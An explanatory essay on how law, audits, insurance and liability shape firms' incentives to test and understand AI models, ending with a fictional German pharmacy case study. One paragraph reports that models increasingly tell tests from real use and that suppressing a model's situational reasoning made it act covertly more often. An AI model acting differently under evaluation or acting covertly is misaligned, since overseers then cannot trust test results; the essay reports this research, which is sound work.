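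Privilege is less dependable than firms may hope. After its 2019 data breach, Capital One had its law firm commission a report from the security company Mandiant, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Routine model testing has the same problem. A firm that relies on a clean test in its defence will usually have to disclose it, and may have to disclose related tests too. Privilege also protects communications rather than facts. If an engineer learns from a privileged report that the assistant gets children's doses wrong and the firm does nothing, she can be asked under oath what she knew about the assistant.

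The drawback for society is that nobody else learns from the test, so forty pharmacy chains might each pay a lawyer to discover the same fault in the same model. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, argues instead for liability rules that make companies investigate the widespread harms they may be causing and disclose what they know.

### New York's hiring audits

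Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even if its audit shows a very low ratio.

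Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search employers' websites for the audits, allowing up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures do not prove that the others broke the law, because its wording lets employers decide whether it applies. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a résumé score 50% of the weight and the interview 30% therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same scorer but weights the two equally probably doesn't. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that its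 tool was not covered, and another had stopped using such tools for New York jobs.

The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though Wright and colleagues could not determine why.

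An employer can rationally withhold an audit. The city can fine it up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit would help the claimant. Wright and colleagues found that no federal body had offered a safe harbour for these audits. The law led some employers to find out how their tools affect people, but it also gave them a reason to keep bad results private.

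For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues then spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city had no public register, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

Many audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues showed that the missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. The required measure can also miss what matters to applicants. For tools that give scores, the audit reports how many people in each group score above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 of the men and 480 of the women score above the median. The ratio is 0.92, well above 0.8. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and these are 130 men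 and 70 women, the ratio among those interviewed is 0.54. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that also found that tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating.

Enforcement gave employers little reason to buy anything better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to DLA Piper, the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency relied on complaints, but rejected candidates are unlikely to complain about software if they don't know it scored them. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. According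 to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency also had trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose that they used AI.

The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Its funding and staff have since grown, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement of the agency's laws in general. Demonstrations could be very useful because an inspector who watches a recruiter use the tool can see whether its score decides who gets an interview.

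### The EU's code and the White House accord

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act. For models that could pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public, its safety chapter requires evaluations that are at least "state of the art". Its suggested methods include question sets, benchmarks, simulations, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. Nearly all of these test what a model does. Under the code, evaluators should also have access to the model's activations where appropriate. This makes some interpretability work possible, but the code doesn't require it.

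"State of the art" has an advantage over New York's fixed ratio because the requirement rises as methods improve, but it also gives developers some room to argue about which methods have become standard. Outside evaluators could help settle this, and the code generally requires developers to use them. A developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as comparable models whose risks have already been assessed, or if the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. The second exception gives developers little reason to help more evaluators become qualified.

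The code also loosely regulates what companies spend. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must give the people responsible for managing risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. They must also assign responsibility for risk assurance. A safety team can cite these requirements when it asks for a larger budget, but the developer decides how much is "appropriate" unless the AI Office, which enforces the rules, disagrees.

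Reuters reported in December that six companies in the United States, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 under a voluntary White House accord. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards. An auditor of internal controls can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, who saw the results and whether anyone could stop a release. That would be useful, but a company could pass with tests too weak to find much. The accord will probably create more demand for evaluations if the January standards require auditors to judge the tests as well as the procedures around them.

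### What insurance does to the calculation

Insurance can weaken the incentive to test. If the firm with the 10% chance of a defect can buy full cover for €400,000 whether or not it tests, spending €100,000 on testing and repairs saves it nothing. An insurer can correct this by charging less to firms that test.

Firms may prefer not to investigate their risks even when insurance is fairly priced. Bajtelsmit and Thistle studied risk-averse firms that can buy insurance at a price that reflects their expected losses. Investigating is a gamble for such a firm, because it may discover that it is in the high-risk group and has to pay more for insurance and precautions. If it stays ignorant, it can insure at an average price. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that avoiding the gamble can be worth more to the firm than better precautions, so that it prefers not to know even when the information is free.

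Many deployers may no longer have such cover. Since January 1, 2026, insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies, according to the opinion article in American Banker. The article also says that AI suppliers' contracts cap the suppliers' liability at 12 months of fees. If the pharmacy chain pays its developer €3,000 a month, it could recover at most €36,000 of a €4 million loss from the developer. Exclusions therefore give a large deployer more reason to test, if it knows about them. They have less effect on a small pharmacy, which would go bankrupt long before it paid the full amount, and they leave its victims worse off.

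Specialised insurance policies can create demand for testing more directly. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers losses from faulty AI tools. Armilla first assesses a tool's performance, and the policy pays out if the tool later does substantially worse. This arrangement favours evaluations because the insurer needs a number it can measure again after a claim. It would be hard to set a premium based on an explanation of how the model represents a patient's age.

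### Evaluations, cheap explanations or interpretability

Most of these duties create demand for evaluations. Behavioural tests are cheap, work through an ordinary interface, can be repeated after each update, and produce a number that a manager can compare with a limit. But New York's employers bought the evaluation that the law specified, and they gained no legal benefit from buying a better one.

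Duties to give reasons are more likely to create demand for cheap explanations. A lender that refuses 50,000 applicants a year needs 50,000 notices, each with a few specific reasons, and few applicants can check whether those reasons drove the decision. Software that produces a plausible list for a cent per notice will sell better than repeated experiments on each application. A regulator could change this by rerunning a random sample of refused applications with the stated reasons removed, and penalising lenders whose models still refuse most of them. This would give lenders an incentive to pay for accurate explanations, or to switch to a scorecard that needs none. Some lenders would fail the check despite giving accurate reasons, because two reasons may each be enough for a refusal.

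The law does the least to encourage interpretability. None of these rules requires firms to inspect a model's internals before launching a product, and such inspections rarely produce a clear pass or fail. Most deployers also can't buy one, because they have no access to the model's activations. Developers that fund interpretability research do so largely for their own reasons, such as finding misbehaviour that their tests miss.

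Spending would be a better measure of demand than the wording of the rules. The two studies of New York's audits counted what employers published but not what they paid, so they can't show whether the law led employers to pay for serious testing or for the cheapest acceptable report. Job advertisements and public contracts could help, but only if they distinguish test design from policy writing, since a firm may call both "AI assurance".

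Interpretability tools could become easier to sell if courts applied the EU's state-of-the-art defence strictly, because running published activation-reading tools before launch would help a developer use the defence. Running them would also be risky. If they revealed the defect, the developer would lose the defence and have a record of when it found out.

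## Deciding how much understanding to require

Anyone drafting such a duty has to decide how much a firm must understand about a system before it may use it. Some researchers would keep opaque systems out of serious decisions wherever possible, while others think it is a mistake to demand understanding.

### Simple models for serious decisions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, no firm should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted about as well. Longer forms are also more likely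 to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin doesn't think explanations solve the problem of opaque models. Even if an explanation method is right 90% of the time, a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data that fit into a table with meaningful columns. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Larger gains came from finding errors in the data, which is easier with a model people can read.

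Later tests on loans support her only in part. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. Each method's score was how often it ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method, a large pretrained network called TabPFN-3, averaged 0.764. In a further experiment on six of the data sets, with 15% of borrowers defaulting, it scored 0.783 and logistic regression scored 0.716. Logistic regression is still the standard method in regulated consumer lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports a similar gap on other loan data. At each method's best cut-off, the share of defaulters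 caught exceeded the share of good borrowers wrongly flagged by 40 percentage points for an opaque method and 29 for logistic regression.

Rudin could fairly object that logistic regression is not the best that interpretable methods can do. She had already criticized comparisons between a decision-tree method from 1984 and a neural network from 2018. Baesens and colleagues did not test the newer interpretable methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) did, but compared them only with each other, and no method was reliably best at sorting cases into two groups, such as defaulters and others. Whether an interpretable method can match an opaque one may depend on the data. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression nearly matched a leading opaque method on one data set (0.701 against 0.716, where 1 is perfect) but did far worse on another (0.358 against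 0.974). The interpretable network that the paper introduces scored 0.955 on the second.

Besides a better ranking, a lender needs an accurate forecast of how many loans will default. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 data sets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right on average. With TabPFN-3's average error, a lender with 10,000 loans would have about 142 more defaults than it forecast, though it could correct for this once it noticed.

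Language models have done worse than conventional methods at ranking borrowers. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026), a language model given a few examples scored 0.72, against 0.79 for a conventional opaque method. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), the best of three small open-weight models scored 0.67, against 0.73 for the conventional method. A frontier model might do better, but a lender that uses one on a table of figures should have to show that it does.

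Rudin's argument is much weaker for an assistant that answers questions about medicines, because no three-rule model can process a parent's written question. The alternative is a pharmacist, who may be unavailable. Rudin's proposed ban applies only where an interpretable model performs as well, so it wouldn't cover this assistant. She also suggests a milder rule, under which firms that introduce opaque models must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. That rule seems better, because it is easy to comply with where the data fit into a table, and a court could use the report to judge whether the firm had a real alternative.

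### The comparison with employees

An employer checks its pharmacists' qualifications and work, and sometimes asks for their reasons, but doesn't study their brains. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

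There is good evidence that people misreport their own reasons. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other picture and asked why they had chosen it. Most didn't notice, and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. A model can also be tested more extensively than an employee, since no pharmacist would answer 3,000 test questions before starting work.

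Peters replies that giving reasons changes how people behave afterwards. A loan officer who explains that she refused someone because of heavy debts will tend to treat the next applicant with heavy debts the same way, and her colleagues can hold her to it. Software that explains a model's decisions has no such influence on the model. A language model may stick to a reason it gave earlier in a conversation, but it usually starts the next application without access to that reason. Peters claims only that this effect sometimes makes human decisions more transparent and trustworthy.

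In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and AI are equally opaque, but thinks that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person and relatively safe. Hill is partly concerned with the fear that AI could destroy humanity while following its instructions, but the argument also applies to ordinary mistakes. Checking only an employee's behaviour works because employers know from long experience that people get tired, cut corners and favour their friends. Employers have no such experience with a model released last month, which may discuss rare drug interactions expertly and then treat a four-year-old as an adult.

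AI mistakes also spread differently from human ones, because different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance, and more accurate models agreed more often. The researchers then simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants independently and at random. Human recruiters also agree with each other, often for good reasons, so 0.3% is too low a benchmark. Still, a borrower rejected by one eccentric loan officer can try another bank, but that may not help if every bank's model makes the same mistake.

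Judging a model by its behaviour also requires seeing how it normally behaves. In *EvalDetectBench*, the newest model from each of three leading developers was better than its predecessors at telling tests from real use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made it act covertly more often. Employees also behave better during an inspection, but their employer also sees them on ordinary days. A firm that relies on the comparison with employees should therefore read the logs of its model's everyday use.

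### Paying for harm regardless of knowledge

Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide how much the firm should have understood. The firm chooses its own precautions and may know of cheaper ones than a legislator would think of.

But strict liability works only when the law recognises the harm and the victim notices it. High prices are generally lawful, so a court that made retailers strictly liable for the prices their software sets would first have to work out a competitive price for each product. A person refused credit may want the true reason and a new decision more than a small payment, and if she never learns the reason, she won't sue. Strict liability is best suited to physical injuries that people notice soon after using a product.

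In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) suggests that no-fault compensation schemes might make sense in defined areas where nobody can trace the harm to one firm. Such a scheme would help victims, but if every firm paid the same contribution, it would give no firm a reason to look for faults.

### The firm that can learn most cheaply

Suppose 1,000 pharmacies use the same model and finding a particular dosing fault costs €20,000. If each pharmacy looks for it, together they spend €20 million. The developer could find it once for €20,000 and email the pharmacies. On this view, the law should place the duty on whoever can learn about faults most cheaply, which is usually the developer.

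Berz makes a related argument about diagnostic AI in English hospitals, excluding generative AI. Doctors can't reasonably be expected to assess a complex system's design and statistics on their own, so Berz would shift part of the burden to the institutions best placed to monitor and explain such systems. Doctors could usually rely on an endorsement from a body such as NICE, which assesses treatments for the National Health Service, as long as they noted its limits and the patient's circumstances.

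But the developer hasn't seen the pharmacy's complaints or its product list, and it may not know what instructions the pharmacy wrote. Baesens and colleagues make the same point about lending, where banks could share evidence about a common model's general weaknesses but each would still have to validate the model on its own borrowers. If the developer alone were responsible, a pharmacy would also have little reason to read the developer's emails.

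Dividing the duty according to where the fault arises makes more sense. A pharmacy whose system gives wrong doses can often locate the fault by sending the same questions to the model with and without the pharmacy's own instructions. The developer was probably better placed to find errors that appear either way, and the pharmacy to find those that appear only with its instructions. Each should have to tell the other what it finds.

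### Duties that nobody can meet

In 1947 a spinal anaesthetic paralysed two patients in an English hospital because disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through invisible cracks. Nobody knew at the time that this could happen. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), which Berz cites, the Court of Appeal found no negligence. Holding the hospital negligent would have punished it without making it safer, since it couldn't have guarded against an unknown danger.

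A duty to explain every output of a frontier model would be even worse. Firms couldn't comply, so they would give the same easily produced, plausible explanations that lenders do.

However, the hospital had no reason to distrust its ampoules, whereas any firm that uses a language model knows that the model has undiscovered faults. The firm can respond by restricting what the model does. In English law, only the kind of error has to be foreseeable, so the first firm to encounter a new kind may be excused, but firms lose that excuse after repeated failures of that kind. Courts also tolerate small known risks. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket club did not have to stop playing even though a ball might occasionally hit someone in the road.

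A firm that can't explain an output can at least keep a record of it. English courts already hold missing records against a defendant, as in *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), where an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements. Berz would extend this approach to AI, so that a defendant who uses a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it".

If no one can explain how an AI system works, that is a strong objection to a duty to explain it, but a weak one to a duty to restrict it and keep records.

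### Six questions, in order

None of these positions works for every use of a model. A judge or regulator can take something from each by asking the following questions in order:

1. How grave is the harm, how many people could it affect, and can anyone undo it? The graver it is, the more searching the firm should have done.
2. What could anyone have discovered at the time? If the answer is nothing, go straight to question 6.
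3. Who could have discovered it? This may be the developer, the deployer or both.
4. What would it have cost them, compared with the harm they could have expected to prevent?
5. What did the firm do with what it learned?
6. Could the firm have limited or stopped the system without understanding it?

The sixth question is often the most important. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard checks the video before anyone acts, the mistake is harmless, even though nobody knows why the system made it. If the same system controls a weapon, there may be no time to intervene. Wood and Rebera think people with good judgment and enough knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. But they warn that a human supervisor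 may be too slow or too trusting to step in, so a firm should test whether its limits on the system work.

A firm planning a launch should ask question 6 right after question 1, because a cheap limit may save it a lot of testing. A judge usually considers question 6 later, because a limit that looks obvious after an accident may have seemed pointless before anyone could have known of the danger.

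The firm needs an explanation of the model when the law entitles someone to reasons, or when the firm can't find an effective limit without one. Otherwise, the questions don't require the firm to be able to explain the model, and they don't create liability where the law provides none.

### One pharmacy, three uses

In January 2027, a fictional online pharmacy in Germany starts using one closed frontier model to set prices, answer customers' medicine questions under the pharmacy's own brand, and automatically decide who may pay in instalments.

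| Use | What the pharmacy tested | What it missed | What the developer knew | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | The model against copies of itself, with two versions of the instructions | A later instruction to "protect margins" raised prices by 8% | Models sometimes keep prices high in simulations | No breach of competition law |
| Medicines | 3,000 realistic questions, with no dangerous answers | The model confuses two strengths of ibuprofen syrup in one answer in 5,000 | Its own tests had found the fault in November, and it told nobody | Both firms liable to an injured child |
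| Credit | Predictions for 5,000 past customers, about as accurate as the old scorecard's | A customer's medicines affect the decision | The model's stated reasons can be wrong, as its public documents warn | Breach of data protection law |

The marketing team added the pricing instruction in February, and nobody repeated the simulation. The price of a pack of hay fever tablets rose from €10 to €10.80. By the end of the summer the pharmacy had sold 150,000 packs, so its customers had paid €120,000 more in total, though each had lost little. Repeating the simulation would have revealed the effect and cost perhaps a few hundred euros. Only the pharmacy could have done this, because nobody else knew about the instruction. The pharmacy was careless, but it probably did nothing unlawful. The model read public prices and had no contact with competitors, so there was no coordination. A legislator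 who dislikes this result would have to change the rule on coordination, since a duty to understand the software would not get the customers their money back.

The medicines case is much more serious. The ibuprofen syrup comes in two strengths, 20 and 40 milligrams per millilitre. A mother has the stronger syrup, but the assistant calculates the dose for the weaker one, so her daughter gets twice the right amount for three days and ends up in hospital with damaged kidneys.

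The pharmacy's 3,000 tests had a 55% chance of missing this fault completely. By the 3/*n* rule, 15,000 tests would have cut that chance to 5%. The extra 12,000 would have cost about $400 in fees and taken pharmacists roughly 400 hours. If the assistant answers 100,000 such questions a year, about 20 will be wrong, so the extra tests would have been worth the money and time.

The family doesn't have to prove any of this. The pharmacy is liable as the manufacturer of a defective product, and the developer as the maker of the faulty component. Neither can claim that the fault was undiscoverable, because the developer had discovered it. These questions matter more when the two firms argue over who pays. The developer knew about the fault and could have warned every customer with one email, which is a good reason to make it bear most of the cost, unless the contract provides otherwise. The pharmacy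 should probably bear some too. Without knowing anything about the model, it could have stopped the assistant from calculating children's doses and passed those questions to a pharmacist.

In the credit case, a woman asks to pay for a €240 nebuliser in three instalments, and the model rejects her request. The pharmacy's letter repeats the model's explanation, which is that her payment history is short. An expert later reruns the decision 50 times, and the model rejects the request 44 times. When the antidepressants are removed from her order history, it rejects the request 11 times.

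The pharmacy could have found this out with a hundred runs costing a few euros. EU data protection law entitles her to an explanation of how the pharmacy actually used her data, and the letter doesn't give one. The law also restricts automated decisions based on health data, generally requiring explicit consent, so the decision is a bigger problem than the letter. The pharmacy's ignorance is no defence to either complaint. Rudin is right here, because the old scorecard predicted defaults about as well and had no field for antidepressants.

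### If the pharmacy ignores a warning

Now suppose that someone at the pharmacy receives a warning about each use in March and does nothing.

In the pricing case, suppose an analyst reports that the pharmacy's margins have risen although its costs haven't. The result stays the same, because knowing that one's prices are high is not illegal. But if a competitor's agent had emailed the pharmacy's agent to propose ending discounts, and the pricing manager had read the message and kept quiet while prices stayed up, a court could treat the pharmacy as part of a concerted practice.

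In the medicines example, the developer emails all its customers about the two strengths of syrup. The head pharmacist reads the email, and the girl falls ill in April. Her family wins its product liability claim as before, and now has a strong negligence claim against the pharmacy too. The split between the two firms changes more, because the developer can argue that it did its part, and the pharmacy will probably end up paying most of the compensation.

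In the credit case, an employee notices that several customers who buy antidepressants have been refused instalments. The pharmacy was already in breach, but the data protection authority can now impose a larger fine because it must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent.

### If the pharmacy chooses an open-weight model

Under the original facts, without the warnings, the result for prices would be the same if the pharmacy ran an open-weight model on its own servers and kept every version, because it could already run all the simulations it needed.

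The pharmacy still has to compensate the girl, but it may be the only firm that does. The EU's product liability directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It isn't clear whether this protects a company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services. The pharmacy could also have examined the model's internals itself, so it will have a harder time arguing that only the developer could have discovered the fault. But it can let the family's expert rerun the conversation, and it can test a repair on the exact version that failed.

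The choice matters most for credit, because the pharmacy can rerun the refusal on the stored version and explain it accurately to the woman. Doing so would meet one legal duty, but the pharmacy would have to admit that it broke another by counting her antidepressants against her. It could have avoided both problems by keeping the scorecard.
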